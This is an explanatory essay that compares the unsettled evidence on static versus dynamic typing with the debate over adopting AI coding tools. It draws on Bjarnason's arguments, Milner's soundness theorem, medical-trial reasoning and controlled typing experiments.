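# Whether a technology needs scientific proof before it is adopted: static and dynamic typing compared with AI coding tools

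## The question and the two technologies

Static typing detects the wrong kind of data, such as text where the code needs a number, before a program runs. Dynamic typing detects it only when the running program reaches the mistake. Programmers have argued for decades over which is better, and they chose their languages without studies that settled the question. They now have a similar argument over AI coding tools, which use a language model to write or change code on request. Some say they can judge these tools by working with them, as they did with their languages. Others say that this experience is misleading and that adoption should wait for research.

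### The case for waiting

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland and the author of a book on the risks of generative models, took the second view in *Trusting your own judgement on ‘AI’ is a huge risk*, published in June 2025. He argued that developers cannot find out whether AI tools work by trying them, and that they have a responsibility to hold off until impartial researchers have tested them.

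Two recent events had provoked him. First, Kenton Varda, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, had published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets one website act for a user on another. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written most of it. In the project's notes, quoted in duncan.dev's *Cloudflare’s OAuth provider written by Claude*, Varda recalled that he started as a sceptic and expected to laugh at the result. The second was an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek, *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. In the passages Willison (2025) excerpted, Ptacek calls the sceptics' arguments unserious and says programmers are responsible for the code they merge, whether or not a model wrote it.

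Bjarnason first argues that one project can show little. Varda worked alone and without a comparison. He might have been as fast by hand, or faster if he had adapted an existing library. Readers have only Cloudflare's word for the quality of the code, and Varda may have had a lucky run with a system whose output varies from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason calls such reports gossip and gives the project the same weight as a blog post that credits echinacea with curing a cold.

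Bjarnason's argument so far would apply to any tool, but his next step is particular to AI. He takes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini the idea that some situations trigger automatic responses that bypass judgement, and that intelligence does not protect against them. He thinks chatbots and coding agents create such situations, and he compares the result to homeopathy. A person with a cold takes a remedy, feels that they recovered sooner than usual, and becomes less sceptical of homeopathy, although the cold would have passed anyway. Because such a trial leaves people worse informed than before, he tells developers to avoid the experiment altogether rather than run it more carefully. For the same reason, testimony from good programmers does not persuade him. Tim Bray, another well-known developer, had thought it very unlikely that all the talented colleagues who reported gains were lying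 or fooled, but Bjarnason thinks it extremely likely that they are fooled.

Bjarnason's analogy with untested drugs adds a separate argument, which would hold even if every developer could measure their own speed perfectly. He says that people barely notice a harm that occurs one per cent of the time, and that some harms do not show up in any single case. He compares AI to a new wonder drug that might turn out like thalidomide, which caused terrible deformities, like paracetamol, which has a low threshold for a lethal overdose, or like penicillin, which loses its effect when whole societies overuse it. The penicillin comparison is the most telling, because a patient who recovers can judge the drug correctly and still know nothing about resistance.

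TypeScript is Microsoft's version of JavaScript, the main language of web pages, with static types added. Bjarnason concedes that the debate over whether to use it also rests on anecdote and self-experiment, and he sees no real evidence that it makes systems safer or teams more productive. But he calls the choice "relatively harmless", since it will not kill anyone or deprive anyone of a bank account or an education. So he does not hold that every technology needs trials before people adopt it. His position depends on AI tools differing from type systems both in how they affect a user's judgement and in how much damage a wrong choice can do.

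Bjarnason reduced his case to four linked problems in a short follow-up, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*. Individuals cannot assess these tools by trying them. Research on software productivity is poor and mostly marketing. The investment boom biases everyone, including researchers. People who only half understand a technology rely on peers and authorities, who at present are probably wrong. The third problem complicates his proposal to wait. In the first essay, he tells readers to wait for impartial research, though he already doubted that anyone could do it during the boom. In the follow-up, he tells them to assume that the boom has affected every study and to wait until the bubble pops. Under that rule, no study from the boom years could shorten the wait, whatever it found.

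In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, Bjarnason (2026) says that his opinion of the technology is roughly what it was four years ago, but his opinion of the industry has hardened. He compares its response to that of manufacturers who read a list of the dangers of lead paint and notice only that it is five per cent cheaper. In *The two worlds of programming* (2026), he traces the disagreement to a split older than AI. Developers who thought software was in good shape welcome a machine that makes more of it, while those who already saw a crisis expect it to get worse. If he is right about this split, better studies may change fewer minds than either side expects.

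### The replies

Programmers discussed the June essay on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. The user rblatz asked what proof anyone had that JavaScript was better than TypeScript, or how anyone knew whether to write in Java, Python, C# or Rust. rblatz said that by Bjarnason's standard, a founder should probably put off starting the company. Another user, tengbretson, asked whether peer review had ever established that an excavator digs foundations better than a shovel.

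Programming languages are a closer parallel to AI tools than the excavator is. With both, the benefit is hard to see and opinions are strong. The excavator's advantage is so large that nobody on a building site could miss it, whereas people disagree about whether AI tools have such an obvious advantage. However, Rblatz did not answer the point about harm.

Others in the Hacker News thread defended the Cloudflare project as evidence. The user colonCapitalDee pointed out that it can be compared with many OAuth libraries written without AI, and that anyone can read the code and judge its quality without relying on Cloudflare's word. On this view, the project is a good case study but not conclusive by itself. The same user planned to try the tools, listen to other people who had tried them, and follow the scientific consensus once there was one.

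Varda also joined the discussion. The library had contained a serious security flaw because it didn't check that the address it sent users to after login was on the approved list, an elementary mistake in OAuth. Varda had planned to check for this and believed he had, and he blamed himself rather than the AI. Both sides can cite this case. Publishing the code let outsiders examine it, as colonCapitalDee said. But an expert reviewer had been confident about the very thing he got wrong, and he couldn't have discovered the mistake from the fact that the library worked well.

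The commenters also disagreed about the research on typing. flatline objected to the TypeScript passage, saying that decades of research show gains from static type checking. Dan42 replied that this research shows no significant productivity gain for either static or dynamic typing. Agentultra, who partly defended Bjarnason, thought there was too little research to draw conclusions about typing or AI tools. Simon Willison, a developer who writes often about language models, hoped Bjarnason would reconsider if good studies contradicted him, but did not expect good studies because he had found most academic papers on programmer productivity disappointing.

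### One function under two regimes

Here is a function in Python, a dynamically typed language. It adds a delivery fee of 5 to a price. The last line calls it with the text "20" instead of the number 20, an easy mistake when the price comes from a web form.

```python
def total(price):
    return price + 5

total("20")
```

Python accepts this file and starts running it, then stops with an error at the addition because it cannot add a number to text. If the faulty call is in a part of the program that handles only refunds, the error does not appear until somebody asks for a refund. JavaScript, which is also dynamically typed, instead turns the 5 into text, joins the two pieces and returns "205" without an error, so a customer who owes 25 gets a bill for 205.

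In the second version the programmer has declared that the price and the result are whole numbers.

```python
def total(price: int) -> int:
    return price + 5

total("20")
```

Python ignores these declarations when it runs the program. A separate type checker reads them beforehand and reports that the last line passes text where the function expects a whole number. The programmer learns of the mistake without running the program, even if that line would rarely run. Python's optional declarations are an example of gradual typing, in which programmers add type checks to part of a program and leave the rest dynamically typed. TypeScript adds similar optional checks to JavaScript. In a language such as Java, the check is compulsory, and a program that fails it cannot run.

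The checker can reject code that would run correctly. The call `total(2.5)` would return 7.5, but the checker rejects it because 2.5 is not a whole number, so the programmer has to go back and widen the declaration. The checker also has limits. If the delivery fee should have been 50, neither static nor dynamic typing would catch the mistake. In *Use Static Types*, ezyang sums up the usual trade-off as ease of prototyping against long-term maintainability. Users also claim benefits beyond error reports. Several people in the Hacker News thread valued types because they let an editor suggest what a programmer can do with a piece of data, which makes code faster to type.

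### What an AI coding tool does

A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and code, and produces text that fits its input. The simplest AI coding tools use a model to complete code. When a programmer types the first line of the function `total`, the tool proposes the rest. A coding agent carries out a task in many steps, running and correcting its own code. Willison (2025) describes its core as a loop that prompts a model and runs each tool the model calls. A developer might tell an agent that the checkout page shows the wrong total. The agent searches the files, finds the function, edits it, runs the project's tests, reads the failures and edits again. The developer then decides whether to accept the change.

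People use AI coding tools in different ways, and a conclusion about one may not apply to another. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (2025), Martin Fowler observed that most people seemed to use the models as fancy auto-complete, while those he knew who got the most value let the model read and edit files directly. He worried that surveys that ignore this difference would mislead people.

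A type checker applies fixed rules, so the same code gets the same answer every time, whereas an AI model given the same request twice may write two different programs. AI tools also change faster than type systems, and a developer who formed an opinion of them in early 2025 was judging products that have since been replaced. The two technologies also work together. An AI agent can run a type checker as it works, and GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) presents type systems as a safety net for code that developers did not write themselves.

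### Proof and evidence

Rblatz asked for proof, which is more than Bjarnason had demanded. Strictly speaking, proof belongs to mathematics, but some claims about type checking can be proved. For a suitably designed language, one can prove that a program that passes the checker will never run into certain type mismatches. (TypeScript gives no such guarantee.) But nobody can prove mathematically that teams with a type checker finish sooner or release fewer bugs, since that depends on how people work. For such claims there is only evidence, meaning observations that make a claim more or less likely. Even weak evidence can be worth considering. Strong evidence may still not settle the argument, as Laurence Tratt pointed out in *The LLM-for-software Yo-yo* when he wrote that an early study of AI tools, even if perfect, was one study.

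A randomised trial uses chance to decide which people or tasks get the tool. The abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. Chance decided for each task whether they could use AI, which tends to divide hard tasks about equally between those done with AI allowed and those done without it.

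In an observational study, researchers look at people who chose for themselves whether to use a tool, or at those people's projects. Dan Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* covers one by Ray and colleagues, who compared 729 projects in 17 languages. The danger in such studies is a confounder, something that affects both who uses a tool and how well they do. For example, careful programmers might prefer static types and also write fewer bugs, and researchers could then mistake the effect of care for an effect of types. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, as Ray and colleagues did for team size and project size, but they have no simple way to measure how careful a programmer is.

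Trials can also have selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out. In METR (2026), a growing number of developers declined to join the study because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

A self-report is a user's own estimate of what a tool did for them. Willison (2025) recorded one from Varda, who said the OAuth library took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or perhaps months by hand. Varda called it a pretty ideal case for AI and said the tools had generally not saved him much time on another Cloudflare system that he knew well. He could count the days he spent on the library, but he had to guess how long it would have taken by hand. Every self-report of time saved includes a guess like this.

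### The comparison argument

Nobody in the thread set out the reply to Bjarnason step by step. Spelled out, it needs something like this:

1. Controlled studies have not settled whether static typing is better than dynamic typing.
2. Programmers were still reasonable to choose between them by experience.
3. AI coding tools resemble typing in the respects that made this reasonable.
4. So programmers may reasonably choose AI coding tools by experience.

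Experiments on typed and untyped languages and observational studies of existing code are both relevant to premise 1. An unsettled result could mean that the difference is small or that the studies were too weak to find it. The argument works in either case. If flatline is right that the research favours static typing, the premise is false as stated, but programmers who chose between static and dynamic typing before that research existed would still be a precedent for adopting a technology without scientific proof.

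No trial can establish premise 2, because it is a judgement about what people were entitled to do. The relevant evidence is historical: how programmers and companies chose, what they could observe afterwards, and how hard it was to reverse a bad choice. Bjarnason comes close to granting the premise for TypeScript, though he criticises the habit behind it, calling the acceptance of gossip as evidence the "original sin" of software development. A stricter critic could say that programmers never had good grounds for their confidence about types, in which case the comparison would have no basis.

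Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Trials that record both how long a task took and how long the developer thought it took can show how inaccurate self-reports are. Records of released software can show effects that an individual developer can't see. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks had only partly reached the software that people ship and use. Results also vary between runs, and Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* found that a handful of tries can support almost any verdict on a model. A defender of the premise can answer that programmers need not trust their feelings about a model when they can read and test the code it writes. This answer works better for correctness than for speed, because a test can show that `total` returns 25 but not how long the function would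 have taken to write by hand.

The conclusion is also limited to individual choice. Programmers may adopt or refuse the tools based on their own experience. This does not establish that the tools work, or that an employer may impose them on a whole staff because a few engineers enjoyed them. Bjarnason's gravest warnings concern adoption across whole societies, in schools and hospitals as well as software companies, and a developer's good week with a coding agent is not evidence about adoption on that scale.

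## What can be known without an experiment

People sometimes know that a tool works without running a trial. They may understand its mechanism well enough to predict what it will do, or its effect may be so large that neither chance nor bias could explain it. Defenders of static typing often appeal to the mechanism, while tengbretson's excavator example and many enthusiastic reports about AI tools rely on the size of the effect. Both are reasonable ways to learn about a tool, but each supports fewer claims than people tend to base on it.

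### What Milner proved

Type soundness means that a program which passes the type checker can never run into a type mismatch. Robin Milner, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, wanted this guarantee because of problems in LISP, a language without static checks. LISP programmers could write one procedure that worked on lists of anything, but they lost time to obscure bugs when, for example, a program treated a number as a list. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), Milner set out to keep the flexible procedures and rule out the bugs.

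Milner worked with a small language. He defined what every expression in it computes, and added a special value, "wrong", for a program that fails while running. A program goes wrong if it uses something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", or if it tries to call something that is not a function. Milner then defined types so that "wrong" has none. He showed for each of the language's six kinds of expression that if the parts have the types assigned to them, the whole does too. So the value of any well-typed program has a type, and since "wrong" has no type, the program cannot produce it. A second theorem shows that Milner's checking procedure accepts only well-typed programs. Siek (2017) writes in *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* that the type system is strong enough to prevent every runtime type error that could occur in that language.

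The guarantee covers every input and every line, including lines that no test reaches. An experiment could sample only some runs, so for this claim a proof is better evidence than any experiment.

But "wrong" has a narrow meaning here. A program that charges the wrong delivery fee does not go wrong in Milner's sense. Neither does one that runs forever, because in his definitions a computation that never finishes has every type. The theorem also assumes a language in which a program cannot change the value of a variable. ML, the language Milner's group used, allowed such changes, and he showed how they could cause trouble. In his example, a function keeps a hidden list and adds to it at each call. One call adds the number 2 and the next adds "true". Under the simplest extension of his rules, the checker treats the result as a list of true-or-false values, although it contains a 2. ML banned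 this pattern. Milner believed that a soundness theorem would hold with the ban, but he had not completed the proof.

### Correct programs rejected and wrong ones accepted

Milner's checker also rejected some programs that would have run correctly. Here is one of his examples, rewritten in Python, where `reverse` reverses any list.

```python
def both(f, a, b):
    return f(a), f(b)

both(reverse, [1, 2, 3], ["x", "y"])
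```

Python runs this and returns the two lists reversed. Milner's system rejects the equivalent program because it requires `a` and `b` to have the same type, and here one is a list of numbers and the other a list of text. The programmer has to write a separate function that applies `reverse` to each list directly. Milner thought this example showed his system's main limitation, and he was unsure how much of a burden such restrictions would be. Some later type systems accept this program, but any sound checker that always finishes has to reject some correct programs, because whether a faulty line will ever run can depend on anything the program computes.

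TypeScript's checker also makes the opposite kind of mistake. The first line below comes from *Soundness*, a page of examples on the TypeScript website.

```typescript
const usersAge = ("23" as any) as number;
console.log(usersAge + 1);
```

The checker accepts the programmer's instruction to treat the text "23" as a number. When the program runs, it prints 231, just as the delivery-fee example gave 205.

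TypeScript's type system is deliberately unsound. The project's published design goals list soundness as a non-goal and call instead for a balance between correctness and productivity. In *Understanding TypeScript*, Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen explain that the designers wanted programmers to be able to add types to existing JavaScript libraries, many of which rely on patterns that a sound checker would forbid. The compiler also removes the types from the finished program, so they are not checked while it runs. Bierman and colleagues identified a safe subset of the language that has a soundness property. They thought the checker for the full language was not good enough for security, but more than adequate for finding bugs and helping an editor suggest code. They based this on TypeScript's early uptake and its users' experience.

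When typing is compared with AI tools, users of TypeScript, the type system Bjarnason and rblatz argued about, cannot appeal to a soundness theorem for the whole language. They have a plausible mechanism that works most of the time, and their own experience of it.

### From a mechanism to a net benefit

Even a perfectly sound checker might not be worth using. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker reports 40 mismatches in a month. Without it, the project's tests would have caught 36 of them, taking five minutes each, and the other four would have reached users and taken two hours each to fix. The checker has saved 11 hours. The team comes out three hours ahead if it spent eight hours writing type declarations and rewriting correct code that the checker rejected, but four hours behind if it spent 15. Milner's theorem holds in both cases, so somebody has to measure to find out which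 case a team is in. This is why researchers have timed programmers working with and without types.

Declaring types can take little work. Milner's checker worked out most types from context, and TypeScript's does much the same. O'Reilly's *Getting to Know TypeScript* gives the example of a program that misspells `toUpperCase` as `toUppercase`. The checker finds the mistake even though the programmer has declared no types. Any test that ran the line would also find it, because JavaScript stops there with an error, so the example doesn't show how much the check adds.

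Philosophers of medicine have studied the same gap. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that even a true description of a mechanism is not enough to show that a treatment helps. Mechanistic reasoning must also link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, such as feeling better or living longer. This chain of inference must have no obvious gaps, and it must allow for the treatment acting through several mechanisms at once, some of them harmful. Howick thinks that some treatments meet both conditions. One is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Doctors already had good evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a wider airway makes breathing easier. Researchers still ran a trial, which found that breathing improved, but Howick questions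 whether it was needed.

Heart-rhythm drugs, unlike radiotherapy, failed to help patients as expected. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and studies had linked disturbed rhythms with sudden death. Drug companies developed medicines to suppress the extra beats. According to the standard account quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021), doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that belief. Its final report on two of the drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients who were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. The trial took only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch,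 1991), and the investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

A doctor could hardly have discovered this from experience. A doctor treating 20 such patients could expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so the doctor could not have noticed the danger from those either. Meanwhile, the doctor could see that the extra beats had gone.

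The philosopher Bennett Holman, whose version of the story Leefmann adopts, objects that the mechanism was never as widely accepted as this account suggests. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US drug regulator and the companies then held a conference on what evidence to require for approving the drugs. Its chairman, who had company support, blocked critical discussion and built a coalition for judging the drugs by suppressed beats instead of deaths. If Holman is right, money did as much damage as bad reasoning about mechanisms, which is close to Bjarnason's worry about the AI boom. Like suppressed beats, the type errors a checker reports and the lines of code an agent writes are easy to count, but they are not what the customer is paying for.

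### Effects too large to need a trial

The best-known argument for doing without trials is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched the medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that some people have survived long falls without a parachute and that parachutes sometimes cause injuries. They also suggested that people who jump without one probably have more psychiatric problems to begin with, so the parachute's apparent benefit might be only a selection effect. They concluded that either common sense is acceptable in exceptional circumstances, or the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a placebo-controlled trial.

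Nobody thinks that psychiatric history could explain the difference a parachute makes, but with smaller effects, that kind of explanation is often correct. Smith and Pell mention hormone replacement therapy. Women who took it had less heart disease than women who did not, and doctors recommended it partly for that reason until randomised trials found that it increased the risk.

*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) proposes a rule of thumb for how large an effect has to be. In one of its examples, a child has a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. The rate of removal is then one in one period with the treatment and zero in 720 without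 it. Glasziou and colleagues count the zero as a half to avoid dividing by zero.

rate ratio = (1 / 1) ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

If the bead had been about to come out by itself at a random moment, the chance of it doing so in those ten seconds would have been 1 in 720. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a treatment effect is very probably real when the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of such a large difference by chance is below 1 in 100. They chose 10 because simulations suggested that a confounder would need implausibly strong links to both the treatment and the outcome to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. For hormone therapy, the ratio was only about 2. In CAST, the death rate on the drugs was 2.4 times the rate on placebo, so the rule would not have justified inferring the harm from casual observation either.

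They did not rely on the one child, even with a ratio of 1,440, because people report successes more often than failures. They looked for a series of cases and found one in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children. They considered that enough to recommend it.

The rule depends on what would have happened without the treatment. A stuck bead stays stuck if left alone, so a sudden change is easy to attribute to the treatment. Colds get better by themselves, and asthma and migraine come and go, so a patient who improves after treatment has learned little about whether it worked. Bjarnason is right that self-experiments like his example of homeopathy for a cold are misleading, but not all self-experiments are.

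Glasziou and colleagues also distinguish whether a treatment works from whether it works better than the alternatives. After one operation for severe heartburn, the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95 per cent to 5 per cent. They conclude that the operation obviously works, but that only randomised trials can show whether it is better than drugs or other operations.

Fifteen years after the satire, researchers ran a real parachute trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). They approached 92 aircraft passengers, and 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. The aircraft were parked and the average jump was from 0.6 metres, so nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. In the BMJ's *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* (2018), Robert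 Yeh and his co-authors explained that when people already believe something works, those who expect to need it most will refuse to risk going without it. The trial then recruits people who had little to gain, and it may find no benefit even if it is well run. METR met a milder form of this problem when developers declined to work without AI.

Yeh and his co-authors think most modern treatments do need trials, because few are anywhere near as effective as a parachute. They warn against applying a trial's result to people the trial left out, which doctors may have done with CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* objects that guidelines extended CAST's result to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data.

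### Which claims about types and AI tools pass

If a language is sound and treats adding a number to text as a type error, knowing how its type system works is enough to establish that a program that type-checks will never try to do this. That knowledge is not enough to establish that types make a team faster, for the reasons in the invented example above.

No soundness theorem covers what a language model writes, and a developer cannot tell from how a company trained the model whether the next function will be correct. That alone is no reason to reject the tools. Howick points out that people took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that doctors still do not fully understand general anaesthesia. Glasziou and colleagues list ether among the treatments whose effects were dramatic enough to accept without a randomised trial. A sound type checker can also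 serve as the safety net GitHub described, because its guarantee holds whether a person or a model wrote the program.

AI tools can do better on the size of the effect. For example, a sports club treasurer who cannot program might have failed for two years to get a booking page working, then get it working in a day with a coding agent. The rate ratio, counted in days, would be 1 ÷ (0.5 / 730), or 1,460, about the same as for the bead. A user's report that a tool did something she could not do at all is the kind of claim that can be accepted without a trial.

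However, the claim passes only if she was really trying for those two years, since otherwise the change may have come from finally setting aside a day for it. Somebody should also count the treasurers who tried an agent and got nowhere. Even then, the claim doesn't cover whether the agent was better than a ready-made booking service or whether the page keeps members' data safe. Cloudflare's OAuth library also worked, but it had a serious security flaw.

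A developer cannot establish from everyday experience that an AI coding tool makes them 20 per cent faster. The effect is far too small compared with the variation between programming tasks, and a quick afternoon may just have been an easy one. Suppose a developer's tasks take an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the tool cuts the average to 50 minutes. By the usual calculation, the developer would need about 250 tasks with the tool and 250 without it, assigned at random, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The improvement may still be real, and over a year it would be worth a lot of money.

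Many claims about AI tools fall somewhere in between. One is Varda's estimate that the OAuth library took a few days instead of weeks or months. If it took four days and would otherwise have taken three working weeks, the ratio is just under 4. If it would otherwise have taken three months, the ratio is about 16. Whether the ratio exceeds the threshold of 10 therefore depends on how long the work would have taken without AI, the only figure Varda had to guess. The threshold comes from medicine, and even there Glasziou and colleagues wanted more research on it. Because programmers differ so much in speed, a comparison between different people might need a higher threshold.

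## Experiments comparing typed and untyped languages

One early attempt to measure how much time a type checker saves involved only one programmer. In 1978, J. H. Morris of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto altered a compiler to write its type errors to a secret file. The programmer finished two programs before reading the file, and had by then found and fixed every mistake in it. Morris asked how much time the messages would have saved. The programmer said hardly any on the program that was entirely their own work, but half the development time on the one that used a complicated library.

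Morris never published this, and the time saved was only a guess. *A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking* (Prechelt and Tichy, 1998) describes his attempt, then tests the same idea with more people and measures how long they took.

### One extra check in C

Prechelt and Tichy used two versions of the language C. In the older one, K&R C, the compiler does not check whether a function call passes the right type of data. If the function `total` adds 5 to a whole number, K&R C accepts `total("20")`, and the running program adds 5 to the memory address where the text is stored. The newer version, ANSI C, reports the mismatch before the program runs.

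Forty volunteers, most of them doctoral students in computer science, each wrote two small programs. One inverted a matrix of four numbers, and the other displayed a file that the user had chosen. Both used Motif, a library for windows and buttons that few of the volunteers knew. Each person wrote one program in each version of C, and chance decided who started with which. Prechelt and Tichy left out four people who attempted only one program, one who deleted the records, and one who took almost ten times as long as the others. The medians for the remaining 34 were:

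| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per program, both programs | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Hours, first program | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hours, second program | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Mistakes left in the finished program | 1 | 2 |
| Serious mistakes the check can detect | 0 | 1 |
| Serious mistakes it cannot detect | 1 | 1 |

With type checking, people handed in far fewer of the mistakes it can detect and about as many of the others, as expected from how it works.

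The effect on speed is less clear. The difference across both programs was not statistically significant, and people were faster with the check only on their second program. Prechelt and Tichy's explanation is that beginners first struggled with Motif's concepts, which type checking doesn't help with, and benefited from the check once they understood the library. In his 2014 review, Luu was not convinced by the experiment, because Prechelt and Tichy compared many measures and only some of the differences were significant. That is a good reason to doubt the result for speed, but a weaker reason to doubt the result for mistakes, where the difference was clear and limited to the kind the check detects.

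The tasks also suited type checking, because the volunteers filled gaps in a nearly complete program and almost every missing line was a library call. Prechelt and Tichy acknowledge that their design cannot show what share of a programmer's mistakes occur in such calls.

Afterwards, 20 of the 33 people whose questionnaires survived said the checking had been very or considerably helpful, and nine said it had helped little or not at all. The overall median times differ by only three minutes. The 20 may well have been right to value a check that prevents mistakes, but nobody could tell from their answers how much time it saved.

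### Whole languages and an invented one

Prechelt (2000) found a much larger difference when he compared whole languages in *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl*. He analysed 80 programs that 74 programmers had written to the same specification. Each program turned telephone numbers into words, using a dictionary and a table that assigned letters to digits. The median working time was 3.1 hours in the four scripting languages, which are dynamically typed, and 10.0 hours in C, C++ and Java, which are statically typed.

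But the two sets of programmers worked under different conditions. The C, C++ and Java programmers were master's students in an experiment, and Prechelt measured their time. They were paid 50 Deutschmarks, less 10 for each failed acceptance test. The others were volunteers from internet newsgroups, and nobody knows how many gave up. The volunteers reported their own hours, which Prechelt (1999), in *My language is "better" than your language*, had asked them to do honestly. Some had thought about the problem for days before they started the clock, and one reported that the design had been "in my subconscious for a few days". The volunteers also had the full test data and the correct answers. They were told to expect much less work than the students, because the problem should be easier in a scripting language.

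Prechelt therefore advised readers to rely only on large differences, and a factor of three may be large enough. His one check on the reported hours was an old rule of thumb that programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. The volunteers' figures fitted it fairly well. The programs in C, C++ and Java were typically two to three times as long as those in the scripting languages, which could explain most of the extra time. However, the two groups of languages differ in much more than typing. A language with good built-in text handling needs fewer lines for this task, whether or not it checks types.

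Programmers also differed a great deal within each group of languages. Prechelt found that the median time of the slower half was 3.0 times that of the faster half for the scripting languages, 2.6 times for Java and 2.1 times for C and C++. The gap between a typical slow programmer and a typical fast one was therefore about as large as the gap between the scripting languages and the others.

Stefan Hanenberg, a computer scientist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, avoided these differences between languages by inventing Purity, a language that resembled Smalltalk and came in two versions, identical except for the type system. None of his 49 students had used it before. Wadler (2011), in *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems*, reports that 25 of them used dynamic typing and 24 used static typing. According to Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type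 Systems* (2012), Hanenberg taught the dynamic version for 16 hours and the static one for 18. The students then had to write a scanner, which splits a text into words and symbols, and a parser, which works out how these fit together.

The students with dynamic typing finished a working scanner significantly faster, in 5.2 hours on average. For the parser, Hanenberg counted how many of 400 test cases each student's program handled correctly and found no significant difference between the groups. According to Never Work in Theory, every student had exactly 27 hours, but in a later paper Hanenberg and others call 27 hours an average. Luu describes the parser result as a difference in time, although Hanenberg measured tests passed.

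Wadler had co-written a textbook that recommends strong typing, yet he welcomed the experiment and said that language design needed more such experiments to become a science. Every participant was a beginner in a simple language that nobody uses, and wrote a new program alone. This design is the experiment's main strength but also its main weakness, because static typing might help more when programmers return to old code or use code written by others. Hanenberg's next experiments dealt with those situations.

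### Java with the types removed

Groovy is a dynamically typed language that runs on the same platform as Java, and programmers can use it as Java without the type declarations. Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues used the two languages to study work on existing code in *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (2013). Thirty-six people, 30 of them students, began the experiment, and 33 finished.

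Participants worked on a program of about 1,300 lines. The researchers made two versions of it so that each person could do every task in both languages. The versions had the same structure but different names, so one looked like a video game and the other like an email program. Five tasks required people to find and use classes, the building blocks of the program, without documentation. Two required them to fix a type error. In one of these, someone had passed two pieces of data to a command in the wrong order. The last two involved semantic errors, where the types match but the program does the wrong thing. In one, a missing instruction left a player on two squares of the board at once.

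| Task | Median minutes, Java | Median minutes, Groovy | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 2 unfamiliar classes | 8.0 | 9.6 | Java faster |
| Use 4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | Unclear |
| Use 6 | 11.9 | 16.8 | Java faster |
| Use 8 | 11.9 | 14.7 | Java faster |
| Use 12 | 11.2 | 17.4 | Java faster |
| Fix type error 1 | 3.3 | 13.6 | Java faster |
| Fix type error 2 | 1.9 | 12.5 | Java faster |
| Fix semantic error 1 | 16.9 | 10.7 | Unclear |
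| Fix semantic error 2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | Unclear |

The differences for type errors are very large, as one would expect. Java's compiler reported the faulty line, whereas the Groovy program failed later and somewhere else. Tracking down a type error without a checker took roughly ten minutes in a small program. The experiment cannot show how often programmers make such errors, because the researchers planted them.

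This study's result on semantic errors is less definite than the usual summary, that types made no difference, because people were faster the second time they did a task. In an invented example, a task takes 20 minutes in Groovy and 15 in Java, and repeating it saves eight minutes. Someone who starts with Groovy takes 20 minutes and then 7 in Java, while someone who starts with Java takes 15 minutes and then 12 in Groovy. Both are faster in the language they use second, although Java has a real advantage of five minutes.

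Hanenberg and colleagues saw this pattern in both semantic tasks. People were significantly faster in the language they used second, whether that was Java or Groovy. They concluded that they had found no difference, but acknowledged that learning could have hidden one. Combining both orders cancels most of the learning, and the combined median time for the first semantic error was six minutes shorter in Groovy. So these tasks don't support static typing, but they don't show that it has no effect.

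Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability of Undocumented Software*, used a similar design with five tasks that all involved finding and using unfamiliar classes. They recruited 33 students in Germany and Chile and analysed 27, leaving out three who gave up and another three because of how they worked. For example, one read the entire program during the second task and then did the next two quickly. This made the times hard to interpret, but reading the code first is a sensible way to work.

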